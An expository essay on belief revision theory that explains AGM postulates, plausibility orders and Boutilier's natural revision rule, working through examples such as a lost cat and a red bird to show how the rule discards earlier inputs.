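# Natural revision: changing beliefs as little as possible, and why it never fully believes what it is told

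## Beliefs as a ranking of possibilities

Belief revision theory studies how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information arrives, especially when that information contradicts something the reasoner already believes. Natural revision is one of the rules logicians have proposed for this. A person who follows it accepts the new information and otherwise changes her ranking of what is more or less plausible as little as possible. This conservatism is appealing, but it has a drawback when several pieces of information arrive in a row. Liberatore (2023) wrote in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* that the rule "is so conservative that it never fully believes". The meaning of this criticism, and whether it identifies a fault, depend on what a belief is and on what happens to the underlying ranking.

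Belief revision took shape as a subject in the 1980s out of two lines of work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*. Computer scientists wanted principled ways to update databases, and philosophers, including Isaac Levi and William Harper, wanted to know when a change of mind is rational. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, then supplied the framework that has dominated since, called AGM after their initials. AGM deals with all-or-nothing belief, so Ann either believes that it will rain tomorrow or does not. Probability theory deals with her being 95% confident of rain, which is a different sort of attitude, as Lin explains in *Belief Revision Theory*.

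### Worlds, orders and beliefs

A small story of Liberatore's will serve as the example throughout. Bruno's cat has escaped from its cage at a railway station, and Bruno believes that it ran out into the street. While he searches there he hears meowing from under a parked truck. Two basic statements are enough to describe his situation:

x = "the cat is outside"
y = "meowing was heard"

A *world* is a complete description of how things might be, given here by assigning true or false to each basic statement. If x means "the cat is outside" and y means "there was meowing", there are four worlds: xy, x¬y, ¬xy and ¬x¬y. With n basic statements, there are 2ⁿ worlds.

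A *plausibility order* ranks the worlds from most to least plausible. Formally it is a relation ≤ between worlds, with v ≤ w meaning that v is at least as plausible as w. The relation is transitive, and it is connected: for any two worlds, at least one is as plausible as the other. Ties are possible, so the worlds fall into levels, and one can write the whole order as a list of levels with the most plausible first:

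[xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]

This order reasonably represents Bruno's beliefs just after the cat ran off and before he has heard anything. The two worlds with the cat outside share the top level, and the other two share the level below. The order doesn't specify *how much* less plausible the lower level is.

Bruno *believes* whatever is true in every world on the top level. In the order above, x is true in both top worlds, so he believes that the cat is outside. The statement y is true in one of them and false in the other, so he has no opinion about meowing.

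The lower levels matter for *conditional belief*. Bruno believes B given A when B is true in all the most plausible A-worlds (worlds where A is true). To find what he believes given ¬x, we skip the top level, which has no ¬x-worlds, and look at the first level that has some. That level contains both ¬xy and ¬x¬y, so given that the cat is not outside, he still has no opinion about meowing. Liberatore gives an equivalent test that is often quicker to apply. It checks whether the most plausible worlds where A and B both hold are strictly more plausible than every world where A holds and B fails.

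A conditional belief differs from belief in the "if" of elementary logic, where A → B means only "not A, or B". Bruno believes both ¬x → y and ¬x → ¬y, because ¬x is false in all his top worlds. Neither belief determines what he would think about the meowing if he found out that the cat had never left the station. That depends on the lower part of the order.

### The AGM postulates

Alchourrón and his co-authors did not start from worlds. They described a person's beliefs by a *belief set* K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. No real person believes all the consequences of her beliefs, and Levi suggested reading K as what she is committed to believing. Write Cn(S) for the set of logical consequences of S, and K ∗ A for the belief set that results when someone with beliefs K revises by the *input* A. The AGM postulates are conditions on K ∗ A. Four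 of them do most of the work in what follows:

- Success: A ∈ K ∗ A. After revising by A, one believes A.
- Consistency: if A is not a contradiction, K ∗ A is consistent.
- Inclusion: K ∗ A ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {A}). One comes to believe nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the input together imply.
- Preservation: if ¬A ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ A. If the input does not contradict the old beliefs, one keeps them all.

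Two more are routine. They require that K ∗ A contain its own logical consequences and that logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. The last two concern inputs of the form "A and B". Together they require that, if B is compatible with K ∗ A, revising by A ∧ B gives the same result as revising by A and then simply adding B.

When A is compatible with K, inclusion and preservation fully determine the new belief set. It is Cn(K ∪ {A}), which means the agent adds A, draws the consequences and gives up nothing. For example, Bruno believes x and has no opinion on y, so on hearing the meowing he should believe both x and y. When A contradicts K, the agent must give up some beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which. If Bruno believes both x and y and learns that at least one of them is false, he can keep only x, only y, or neither, and all three outcomes are consistent.

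In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern object even to success, one of these modest conditions. They describe a scientist who believes that heavy things fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a tiny novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial probably won't convince her that weight makes no difference. The usual defence is that the input stands for what a person has already decided to accept, and that the decision lies outside the theory. That reading makes success close to trivial, but leaves open how firmly she accepts the input, and for which circumstances.

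Lin adapts a subtler case against preservation from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so she gives up her opinions about those two and keeps the one about Satie. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This is compatible with everything she now believes, since Verdi may have been French, but it seems reasonable for her to stop believing that Satie was French. Lin shows that a ranking can reproduce her behaviour only if some worlds in it are incomparable, meaning neither tied nor ranked one above the other. Natural revision works on connected orders, which always satisfy preservation, so anyone who finds the example convincing has an objection to the rule that doesn't depend on its special features.

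### What the postulates have to do with rankings

The postulates and the plausibility orders turn out to be two descriptions of one thing. Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, proved this for nested "spheres" of worlds around the current beliefs, which Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, pictures as an onion; each new layer of the onion is one level of the order. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave the version for languages with finitely many basic statements in 1991. Write min(A) for the set of most plausible A-worlds. A way of revising K satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when there is a plausibility order whose top level consists of the worlds where all of K is true, and such that for every consistent input A

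K ∗ A = the set of sentences true in every world of min(A).

Lin describes belief revision in three steps: ruling out the worlds where the input A is false, ruling out all but the most plausible of the rest, and believing whatever holds in all the worlds that remain. So after learning A, one believes what one already believed given A.

The recipe satisfies the postulates. Every world in min(A) is an A-world, so success holds. If A is consistent and there are finitely many worlds, there is a most plausible A-world, so the new beliefs are true in at least one world and therefore consistent. If A is compatible with K, some world on the top level satisfies A, and min(A) is the part of the top level where A holds, which gives both inclusion and preservation. The postulates for conjunctions hold because, when some worlds in min(A) satisfy B, those worlds are also the most plausible ones satisfying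 A ∧ B.

We can also recover Bruno's order if we know only how he would revise his beliefs on each possible input. For each pair of worlds, we ask what he would believe if he learned only that one of the two is actual. If he would settle on one, that world is the more plausible; if he would settle on neither, they are tied. For the worlds xy and ¬x¬y, the input is "the cat is outside if and only if meowing was heard". With the order [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], he would conclude xy. The postulates about conjunctions ensure that these pairwise comparisons form a single transitive ranking.

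*On An Error In Grove's Proof* identifies a mistake in Grove's argument that the sphere construction satisfies the postulates, and offers two repairs. According to *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021), Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem, as worded, guarantees an order for every well-behaved way of revising, but does not by itself guarantee a way of revising for every suitable order. Both guarantees hold in finite propositional logic, the setting of the cat example.

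### The Ramsey test

The link between revision and conditional belief has a name. The Ramsey test, after a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey that Stalnaker and others developed, is the principle that a person accepts "if A, then B" exactly when she would believe B after revising by A:

A ⇒ B is accepted in K if and only if B ∈ K ∗ A.

Given the representation result, the Ramsey test restates the definition of conditional belief. But if we put the accepted conditionals into the belief set K alongside ordinary sentences, a larger belief set must contain all the conditionals of a smaller one it includes. Any belief that survives an input for one person must then survive it for anyone who holds all the same beliefs and more. This requirement is too strong. A person who believes only that there was meowing will still believe it when she learns that the cat is not outside, but someone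 who also believed that the cat was outside, and took the noise for meowing largely for that reason, may not. Peter Gärdenfors used this tension to prove that the test, applied this way, conflicts with plausible postulates for revision. Levi kept the test but left the conditionals out of the belief set, which makes them facts about the order instead.

### The part of the order that AGM leaves open

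Compare two people, both of whom believe x and y:

[xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]
[xy | ¬xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y]

Now both people learn ¬x when a station employee telephones to report that the cat is in an office, drinking milk. In the upper order, the most plausible ¬x-worlds are ¬xy and ¬x¬y, which are tied, so the person with that order no longer has an opinion on whether there was any meowing. In the lower order, ¬xy alone is the most plausible ¬x-world, so the other person still believes there was meowing. The two started with the same beliefs and learned the same thing, but their new beliefs differ.

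Booth and Chandler, in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision*, report a broad consensus that equal beliefs need not lead to equal revisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's belief about Smith's vote rests on his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob expects her not to.

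This does no harm in a single revision, since the order is given and the recipe applies, but it causes trouble in *iterated revision*, several revisions in a row. If Bruno starts again from his first order, [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], and revises by y, the postulates require the new top level to be xy alone. They place no condition on how the other three worlds are arranged. Three worlds can be ranked, with ties, in thirteen ways, and AGM allows all of them, including both of the orders just compared. If the next input is ¬x, Bruno's belief about the meowing depends on the relative position of ¬xy and ¬x¬y. In five of the thirteen orders he still believes that he heard meowing, in three he has no opinion, and in five he comes to believe that there was none.

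Friedman and Halpern note that if a second input B is compatible with K ∗ A, the postulates do settle the outcome as K ∗ (A ∧ B), as if both pieces of information had come at once. So as long as nothing Bruno hears contradicts what he has come to believe, his original order determines all his later beliefs. The postulates leave the outcome open only when a later input overturns an earlier conclusion, and this is where the rules for iterated revision differ.

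Huber's example of a woman called Sophia shows the same gap. She expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and she believes that weather forecasts are never wrong. On Monday she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, and since she is surer of forecasts than of Wednesday's sunshine, she gives up the sunshine. Tuesday then turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are less reliable than she thought. She used her old ranking to revise her beliefs on Monday, but AGM provides no new ranking to go with her new beliefs, so she has no basis for choosing between the two explanations.

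A related difficulty arises when a person is told something they already believe. By the postulates, if A is in K, then K ∗ A is K. Friedman and Halpern object that being told A again may well make the person believe it more firmly, so that the belief would survive a later contradiction that would otherwise have removed it. A belief set cannot represent this change, but an order can, because its lower levels can shift while the top level stays the same.

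The usual remedy is to revise the whole order. This follows what Gärdenfors and Hans Rott called the principle of categorical matching, which says that a revision should produce the same kind of object as the one it revises. A rule for iterated revision therefore takes a plausibility order and an input and returns a new plausibility order, whose top level determines the new beliefs. Natural revision is one such rule. Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that AGM is too weak to protect conditional beliefs through a sequence of observations, and they proposed four further postulates to limit the choice of rule.

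Booth and Chandler doubt that even a ranking is enough to determine how beliefs should change. Suppose you believe that neither Pam nor Sam will come to a party, because the venue is far out of town. If you heard that one of them was coming, you would still expect the other to stay away, and if you heard only that at least one was coming, you could not guess which. This fixes the ranking of the four possible worlds. Now you hear that Pam is coming, and then that Sam is coming. If they are strangers, you will expect both. If you firmly believe that they cannot stand each other, you may conclude that Pam has made other plans. The ranking was the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the ranking can give both answers.

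One can reply that "Pam and Sam dislike each other" ought to be a third basic statement, and that the rankings of the resulting eight worlds would differ. Booth and Chandler answer with a reasoner whose language contains only the two statements about the party, and who still might or might not treat one as evidence against the other. They find it unattractive to say that orders suffice for everyone except her. Their argument counts against orders as a complete theory of belief. It is much weaker where the language is rich enough to state the connections a person relies on, though even then a great deal depends on which of those connections the description of the case includes.

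## What it means to change as little as possible

Suppose Bruno's language is rich enough for a plausibility order to represent everything that matters about his beliefs. When he hears the meowing, AGM still leaves him thirteen new orders to choose from. The advice to change as little as possible is ambiguous, because a revision changes both the set of beliefs and the order behind it, and keeping one change small is not the same as keeping the other small. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, remark that it is not always clear which of them a principle of minimal change is about. People in the AGM tradition have mostly meant the set of beliefs, whereas natural revision minimises changes to the order.

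### Minimal change to the set of beliefs

The founders of AGM and many later writers presented it as a theory of minimal change, in which you give up as few old beliefs as possible when you accept something new. In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott collects many such statements, some of them Rott's own, and argues that the theories do not rest on this idea. Rott is criticizing the usual explanation of the theories, not the theories themselves.

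Suppose Bruno believes that the cat is outside (x) and that there was meowing (y), and then learns that the cat is not outside. He could keep believing y or stop having an opinion about it. For each option, we can list the beliefs he gains and loses. Neither list contains the other, even though keeping y looks like the smaller change. If he gives up his opinion on y, he loses the belief "x or y", which he would have kept by keeping y. If he keeps y, he gains the belief "not x, and y", which he would not have gained by giving up his opinion on y.

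Rott proves that this happens whenever the input A contradicts the old beliefs. If two different belief sets are consistent, logically closed and contain A, one of them must contain some statement B that the other lacks. The set without B has lost "not A, or B", and the set with B has gained "A and B". By this measure, every consistent way of accepting A is a minimal change, so the advice to change as little as possible excludes none of them.

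Counting only lost beliefs gives a worse result. If Bruno suspends judgement about the meowing, he keeps the old belief "if x, then y", but if he comes to believe that there was *no* meowing, he keeps the stronger "x if and only if y". This measure therefore favours concluding that there was no meowing over having no opinion. In general, a person who minimises losses must end up with an opinion on every question, however little she knew before. Rott shows that the same happens to someone who cares only about keeping her *true* beliefs.

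The AGM postulates permit this extreme, and they permit the opposite one too. *Full meet revision*, which Alchourrón and Makinson studied in 1982, works as follows:

K ∗ A = Cn(K ∪ {A}) if ¬A ∉ K
K ∗ A = Cn({A}) if ¬A ∈ K

Full meet revision adds the input to the old beliefs if they are compatible. If the input contradicts them, one keeps only the input and its consequences. When the station employee telephones, Bruno would stop believing that he heard meowing, and he would also forget when his train leaves. Yet full meet revision satisfies every AGM postulate. Preservation applies only when the input is compatible with the old beliefs. When it isn't, inclusion holds trivially, because an inconsistent set implies everything. Full meet revision corresponds to an order of worlds with just two levels. The worlds that fit the current beliefs are on top and all the others are tied below, so after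 an input that contradicts the beliefs, every world where the input is true is equally plausible.

Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, quote Rott, who calls it "a pure myth" that minimal change is the foundation of theories in the AGM tradition. They draw the same conclusion from full meet revision, because the postulates don't constrain how many old beliefs survive when an input contradicts the current ones.

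A defender of AGM can reply that nobody recommends full meet revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a limiting case, technically useful but highly unrealistic. With a finer order, one moves to the worlds closest to one's old beliefs among those where the input is true, and this does sound like minimal change. Rott answers that the postulates guarantee only that some suitable order exists. Showing that the order measures closeness to the old beliefs takes a further argument, and a two-level order satisfies the postulates as well as any other.

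Rott also rejects a second maxim, which uses the order more directly: when something has to go, give up the belief that is least *entrenched*. A belief is more entrenched the further down the order one must go to find a world where it is false. Suppose Bruno's order is

[xy | x¬y | ¬xy | ¬x¬y]

and he learns ¬x. He believes y, and he believes "if y, then x" in the sense of elementary logic. These two together imply x, so he cannot keep both. The belief y already fails on the second level, in x¬y, while "if y, then x" first fails on the third, in ¬xy. By the maxim he should give up y. But the most plausible ¬x-world is ¬xy, so the AGM recipe has him keep y and give up the more entrenched belief. Rott finds nothing wrong with this outcome, and takes it to show that the maxim misdescribes what the recipe does.

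These arguments concern only sets of beliefs, so minimal change could still be a useful guide if we apply it to the order. Rott considers this as one way to rescue the idea. Once a person's state of belief includes an order, we can ask how far one state is from another, and Rott's observation about belief sets no longer applies.

### The rule

Booth and Meyer trace the idea of natural revision to work the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn published in 1988. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier named it and developed the first full theory. He set out the rule in *Sequences of Revisions* (1992), a technical report at the University of British Columbia, and papers from 1993 and 1996 made it widely known. Rott arrived at an equivalent rule that uses the entrenchment of sentences instead of the plausibility of worlds.

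Boutilier had practical reasons to care about sequences of revisions. Suppose a technician runs one test after another on a faulty machine. The first result suggests that component A is broken, and the second suggests that the fault lies in component B and not in A. It would be a mistake to revise by the conjunction of the two results. It would often also be a mistake to discard the first result, since it may affect how she should interpret the second. So she needs a new plausibility order after each test.

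The undisputed part of the new order is its top level, which must be min(A), the most plausible worlds where the input is true. Boutilier calls this the Basic Requirement and concedes that from a purely logical point of view there may be nothing more to say.

With two levels, the Basic Requirement is enough to determine the new order. The worlds in min(A) go to the top, and all the others must go to the bottom. Boutilier calls this "paranoid" revision; it is full meet revision again. With three levels, there is a choice. Suppose min(A) is only part of a level. Moving those worlds to the top leaves the rest of their old level behind, so to keep three levels, some worlds from different levels have to be merged. One could merge the remainder with a neighbouring level, divide it between two, or merge the other two levels. Each option would change how plausible some worlds are relative to others,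 and nothing in the input justifies that. Boutilier leaves the remainder where it is, as a level of its own, and lets the order grow to four levels.

That is the whole of natural revision. Find the most plausible worlds where the input is true, move them to the top, and leave everything else as it was. In Liberatore's notation, slightly adapted, let the order be [L₀ | L₁ | … | Lₘ], and let Lₖ be the first level that contains an A-world. Natural revision by A gives

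[min(A) | L₀ | … | Lₖ₋₁ | Lₖ \ A | Lₖ₊₁ | … | Lₘ]

where Lₖ \ A is what remains of Lₖ after its A-worlds have gone. If nothing remains, one deletes the empty level.

One can also define the rule by a condition on pairs of worlds. Write ≤ for the old order and ≤′ for the new one. Booth and Meyer call the condition (CBR):

(CBR) For all worlds v and w outside min(A), v ≤′ w if and only if v ≤ w.

The AGM postulates determine the top level and (CBR) determines the rest, so together they leave exactly one order.

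Take Bruno's first order, [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], and let him hear the meowing. The most plausible y-world is xy, on the top level. It moves up to a level of its own, x¬y stays behind, and the other two worlds remain tied at the bottom:

[xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]

If he had learned x, which he already believed, nothing would have moved, because min(x) was the top level to begin with. Boutilier proves this for every input that a person already believes. So natural revision cannot represent a belief becoming firmer when a person hears the same thing again, which Friedman and Halpern wanted to allow for.

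### Measuring the change in an order

To say that natural revision changes the order as little as possible, we need a way to compare changes. An order is a relation, so it is a set of pairs v ≤ w. Liberatore defines the difference between two orders as the set of pairs that belong to exactly one of them. One order is closer to the original than another if its difference from the original is a proper subset of the other's.

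Bruno's first order contains twelve pairs. Four compare a world with itself, and four place a world where the cat is outside above one where it is not. The other four come from the two ties, since tied worlds are each at least as plausible as the other. After he revises by y, x¬y is no longer as plausible as xy, so the pair x¬y ≤ xy is removed. The other eleven pairs remain and none are added, so exactly one pair has changed.

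AGM permits thirteen orders here, all with xy alone on the top level, so none of them contains the pair x¬y ≤ xy. Natural revision removes only this pair from the original order, and the other twelve orders each require at least one more change. The order [xy | ¬xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y], for example, differs from the original in four pairs. Breaking both ties removes two pairs, and reversing the comparison between x¬y and ¬xy removes one and adds another.

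Liberatore proves that no order that accepts the input is strictly closer to the old order than the one natural revision produces. The theorem also covers conditional inputs, but the argument is short for simple ones. Natural revision by A changes only comparisons between a world in min(A) and a world where A is false. Suppose some other order also accepts A, and all its changes are among those natural revision makes.

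Suppose another order accepts A and differs from the original order only in ways that natural revision does too. Natural revision does not change how any two A-worlds compare, so the other order doesn't either, and its most plausible A-worlds are still the ones in min(A). Because the other order accepts A, its top level contains only A-worlds, so that level is exactly min(A). Every comparison that involves a world in min(A) is therefore the same as under natural revision. Natural revision leaves all the remaining comparisons unchanged, and so does the other order. The two orders are therefore the same, so it is impossible to accept A by making only some of the changes that natural revision makes.

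The theorem doesn't imply that natural revision is closer to the old order than every alternative. Some alternatives are neither closer nor further away. Let Bruno start again from [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y] and learn that the cat is not outside. Natural revision moves both ¬x-worlds to the top:

[¬xy, ¬x¬y | xy, x¬y]

This reverses four comparisons and so changes eight pairs. Compare an order that moves up only one of the two worlds:

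[¬xy | xy, x¬y | ¬x¬y]

Here too Bruno believes that the cat is not outside, and only five pairs have changed. One of the five changes breaks the tie between ¬xy and ¬x¬y, which natural revision preserves, so neither set of changes contains the other. If we measured change by the number of changed pairs, the second order would be the smaller change, and Bruno would come to believe that he had heard meowing because someone telephoned about the cat. Liberatore notes that numerical distances like this can lead to different minima, and that natural revision does not treat a change in one comparison as equivalent to a change in another.

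The Basic Requirement excludes the second order because the two ¬x-worlds were equally plausible, so both belong on the new top level. The requirement fixes the outcome of every comparison that involves a world in min(A), and natural revision changes no other comparisons. Any other order that meets the requirement makes all the same changes and some further ones, so natural revision stays closest to the old order whether we compare sets of pairs or count them. "As little as possible" therefore means as little as the new beliefs allow, where the old order determines those beliefs.

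### The case for conservatism

Boutilier's main argument is that conditional beliefs are information too. The usual reason for not giving up a belief without need is that information is valuable and takes effort to acquire. If Bruno has an opinion about where the cat would be if it were not in the street, that opinion took as much experience to form as his opinion that it is in the street. If we protected the second opinion but let the first change arbitrarily, we would be applying that reasoning to only part of what he knows. New information should not, in general, change a person's view of how important most of her other beliefs are, and the order represents that view.

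Boutilier can also state exactly which conditional beliefs survive. Suppose a person revises by A, and ask what she now believes given some statement B. There are two cases:

- If her new beliefs rule out B, then she believes C given B exactly when she did so before.
- If her new beliefs are compatible with B, then she believes C given B exactly when she previously believed C given "A and B".

The first case follows from (CBR), because no B-world is on the new top level and so the B-worlds keep their order relative to one another. In the second case, the AGM postulates determine the answer. So a conditional belief changes only where those postulates require it.

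Bruno's order after he hears the meowing, [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y], contains examples of both. Given that there was no meowing, he still believes that the cat is outside. Given that the cat is not outside, he still has no opinion about the meowing. Given that the cat *is* outside, he had no opinion about the meowing before, but now he believes that there was meowing. This change was unavoidable, since he believes that the cat is outside and has just accepted that there was meowing.

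The rule also has the advantage of giving a single answer in every case from the order and the input alone, so there is no need to say how reliable the source was or attach a number to the new belief. At each step, it produces exactly the beliefs that AGM requires, given the order at that step. It also satisfies the four additional postulates that Darwiche and Pearl proposed for sequences of revisions, and Booth and Meyer describe it as the most conservative of the rules that do.

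Over a sequence of inputs, the rule keeps every distinction that a person has already drawn. It can split a level in two, but it never merges two levels or adds worlds to an existing one. Boutilier derives from this that a later set of beliefs is never just a part of an earlier one. When a person learns that she was wrong, she may lose many beliefs, but she always gains at least one. Full meet revision does not preserve the order in this way, since it merges all the implausible worlds into one level each time.

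Boutilier also proved that after any number of natural revisions, a person's beliefs are the same as if she had revised her original order just once, by the conjunction of some of the inputs she received. She can therefore work out what she now believes from the original order and a record of the inputs, without the orders in between. The theorem applies only to her beliefs. The order she ends up with usually differs from the one a single revision would have produced, and so do her responses to later inputs.

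The drawback is that the conjunction may leave out some of the inputs. It includes all of them as long as each is compatible with what the person believes when it arrives. When the first contradiction arrives, Friedman and Halpern say, the person in effect returns to the latest point in the sequence at which the new input would have been compatible with her beliefs, adds it there, and ignores everything she learned after that point. They object that Boutilier doesn't say what kind of observation would deserve this treatment, and that his only argument for it is that it keeps changes to the ranking small. They say this aim seems reasonable in the abstract, but less so when one sees what it implies about particular observations, as in the counterexample that Darwiche and Pearl brought against the rule.

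## The counterexamples

In Darwiche and Pearl's example, a woman sees a strange animal from a distance and believes it is a bird because it looks like one. As it comes closer, she sees clearly that it is red, so she believes it is a red bird. To remove any doubt, she calls in an expert, who examines the animal and concludes that it is not a bird. Booth and Meyer, who retell the story, think it is reasonable for her to keep believing that the animal is red, since an animal can be red without being a bird.

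Natural revision gives a different answer. Write b for "it is a bird" and r for "it is red", and suppose that at first she has no opinion about the colour, whether or not the animal is a bird. Her plausibility order changes like this:

- First impression: [br, b¬r | ¬br, ¬b¬r]
- She sees that it is red: [br | b¬r | ¬br, ¬b¬r]
- The expert says that it is not a bird: [¬br, ¬b¬r | br | b¬r]

When she saw the colour, br moved above b¬r, but the two worlds without a bird stayed tied. The expert's verdict moves both to the top. The animal is red in only one of them, so she stops believing that it is red, although she saw the colour herself and the expert said nothing about it.

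### The lost cat

The story of Bruno's cat has the same form. Suppose Bruno starts out with no opinions at all, so that all four worlds share one level:

[xy, x¬y, ¬xy, ¬x¬y]

The cat bolts from its cage and disappears down the stairs, and Bruno comes to believe x, that it is outside. The two x-worlds move up together:

[xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]

As already shown, hearing the meowing (y) moves only xy up:

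[xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]

Then the station employee telephones, and he learns ¬x. The most plausible ¬x-worlds are ¬xy and ¬x¬y, still tied, and both go to the top:

[¬xy, ¬x¬y | xy | x¬y]

Bruno now believes, as he should, that the cat is not outside, but he no longer has an opinion about whether there was meowing. Liberatore calls this a gross mistake, because Bruno was surer of the meowing than of where the cat was.

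The problem arises at the second step, before the telephone rings. Hearing the sound separated xy from x¬y but left ¬xy and ¬x¬y tied, so the new order reflects the meowing only for the case where the cat is outside. Hearing it again would not help, since natural revision changes nothing when a person learns what he already believes. Other observations would be lost in the same way. If Bruno had also seen paw prints and a tail, each observation would have split only the top level, leaving all the worlds with the cat indoors tied, and a single telephone call would have made him lose all three beliefs.

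The outcome also depends on when he hears the sound. Suppose he hears the meowing first, before he has any view about the cat, then comes to believe that the cat is outside, and finally learns that it is not:

- After y: [xy, ¬xy | x¬y, ¬x¬y]
- After x: [xy | ¬xy | x¬y, ¬x¬y]
- After ¬x: [¬xy | xy | x¬y, ¬x¬y]

This time he still believes that there was meowing. He has learned the same three things, and in both cases he learned last that the cat is not outside. The only difference is whether he already believed that the cat was outside when he heard the sound.

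### The general fault

In both stories the last input contradicts something the person believes, and the input before it is lost. Booth and Meyer state the general principle under the label (CB):

(CB) If ¬B ∈ K ∗ A, then K ∗ A ∗ B = K ∗ B.

Here K ∗ A ∗ B is the set of beliefs a person holds after she revises by A and then by B, with the order updated in between. If B contradicts what she believes after learning A, she ends up with exactly the beliefs she would have had from learning B alone. In Bruno's case, A is the meowing and B is the news that the cat is not outside.

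The principle holds whatever order the person starts from, and the proof uses only the definition of the rule. After she revises by A, the top level of her order is min(A). If she now believes ¬B, all the B-worlds lie outside min(A). By (CBR), worlds outside min(A) keep their relative order, so the most plausible B-worlds are the same as before she learned A. When she learns B, she comes to believe whatever is true in all of those worlds, so her beliefs are the same as if she had never learned A.

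The converse also holds. Take any two worlds outside min(A), and let B be a statement true in only those two worlds. After learning A, the person believes ¬B, so by (CB) she responds to B as she would have if she had not learned A. Her response to B shows how she ranks the two worlds, so their ranking has not changed, as (CBR) requires. Given the AGM postulates, then, natural revision is the only rule that satisfies (CB), and anyone who rejects (CB) must also reject natural revision.

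This makes the counterexamples awkward for Boutilier's case for conservatism. By the Ramsey test, (CB) restates Boutilier's result that conditional beliefs survive when the new beliefs rule out their condition. Keeping such beliefs seemed like an advantage because they take effort to acquire. But when he hears the meowing, Bruno keeps his *lack* of opinion about meowing in the case where the cat is indoors. That took no effort, since it is left over from his initial total ignorance.

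Darwiche and Pearl themselves accept a weaker principle, which applies only when the two inputs contradict each other:

(C2) If B logically implies ¬A, then K ∗ A ∗ B = K ∗ B.

If someone tells Bruno that the cat is outside and then corrects himself, it makes sense for Bruno to ignore the first report. (CB) treats inputs that nobody has corrected the same way. When the telephone call contradicts Bruno's belief about the cat, he also ignores the meowing because he heard it while he held that belief.

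*Bounded Revision* (Rott 2007) calls natural revision "conservative revision" and describes it by two cases. If B is compatible with K ∗ A, the AGM postulates already determine the outcome. Otherwise (CB) applies, so (CB) contains everything specific to natural revision.

In a well-known remark that Booth and Meyer quote, Rott (2003) says in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief. Part II* that a person who follows the rule embraces the latest input without reservation but treats the one before it "with utter disrespect". This is true only when the latest input contradicts her beliefs. Otherwise she keeps both.

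The order shows why the last-but-one input is so easy to lose. When a person learns some A that she did not already believe, the second level of her new order contains only worlds where A is false, so A is as weakly entrenched as a belief can be. Although an input overrides any older belief it contradicts when it arrives, once accepted it is among the first beliefs to be given up. After Bruno hears the meowing, y fails on the second level and x only on the third, so he holds what he has just heard less firmly than his older belief about the cat. Yet if the sound had contradicted that older belief, he would have given the older belief up.

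Rott considers this treatment of recency incoherent, because if newer information deserves priority over older information, it should also be held more firmly afterwards. One can reject the premise, since an old and careful measurement may deserve more trust than a fresh rumour. But then it is unclear why the newest input should always take priority when it arrives. In *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief. Part I* (1999), Rott himself sets out to develop a conservative theory of belief change under weaker assumptions than AGM's, and concedes that a "decisive weakness" of Boutilier's approach carries over to it.

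### Losing a belief and believing the opposite

In the introduction, Liberatore sums up the cat story as "No sound was heard", which overstates the result. In Bruno's final order ¬xy and ¬x¬y are tied, so he has no opinion about whether there was any meowing. He has lost a true belief without gaining a false one, which is less alarming if you think false beliefs are worse than missing ones.

A different starting order leads to a worse result. By (CB), what Bruno believes about the meowing after the telephone call is whatever he would have believed, before he heard it, on learning that the cat was not outside. According to the story, the streets around the station are no place for cats. So he might have expected to hear meowing only if his own cat was out there:

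[xy, x¬y | ¬x¬y | ¬xy]

He hears the meowing, and then the employee calls:

[xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y | ¬xy]
[¬x¬y | xy | x¬y | ¬xy]

He now believes there was *no* meowing, a few minutes after he heard it. Some people might wonder whether they had misheard, but the sound in the story was clear, so it should have counted against his expectation about the neighbourhood. Under natural revision it doesn't count at all. The independence postulate, which Booth and Meyer use to exclude natural revision, would not protect his belief in the meowing here, because it covers an input only if the person's earlier order left that input open.

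The loss need not be permanent. Go back to the original story, where Bruno's last order was [¬xy, ¬x¬y | xy | x¬y], and suppose that the employee rings again to say that the cat in the office belongs to somebody else and that Bruno's cat is still outside. The most plausible x-world is xy, so it moves to the top:

[xy | ¬xy, ¬x¬y | x¬y]

Bruno again believes that he heard meowing, though he has heard nothing new. Booth and Meyer write that under (CB), a person must ignore an observation "as if it had never taken place". This is true of her beliefs just after the contradiction, but her order still keeps a trace of the observation, and that trace can affect her beliefs again later. Still, it is odd that Bruno's opinion about a sound he heard should change with each report about the cat.

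### The argument against the rule

The examples support an argument with three premises:

1. What the person observed is independent of the belief that turns out to be false.
2. Information that is independent of a false belief should survive the discovery that the belief is false.
3. Under natural revision, the person loses the information.

Natural revision therefore sometimes gives the wrong answer. The third premise is the most secure, because (CB) guarantees it except when the person would have believed the information anyway.

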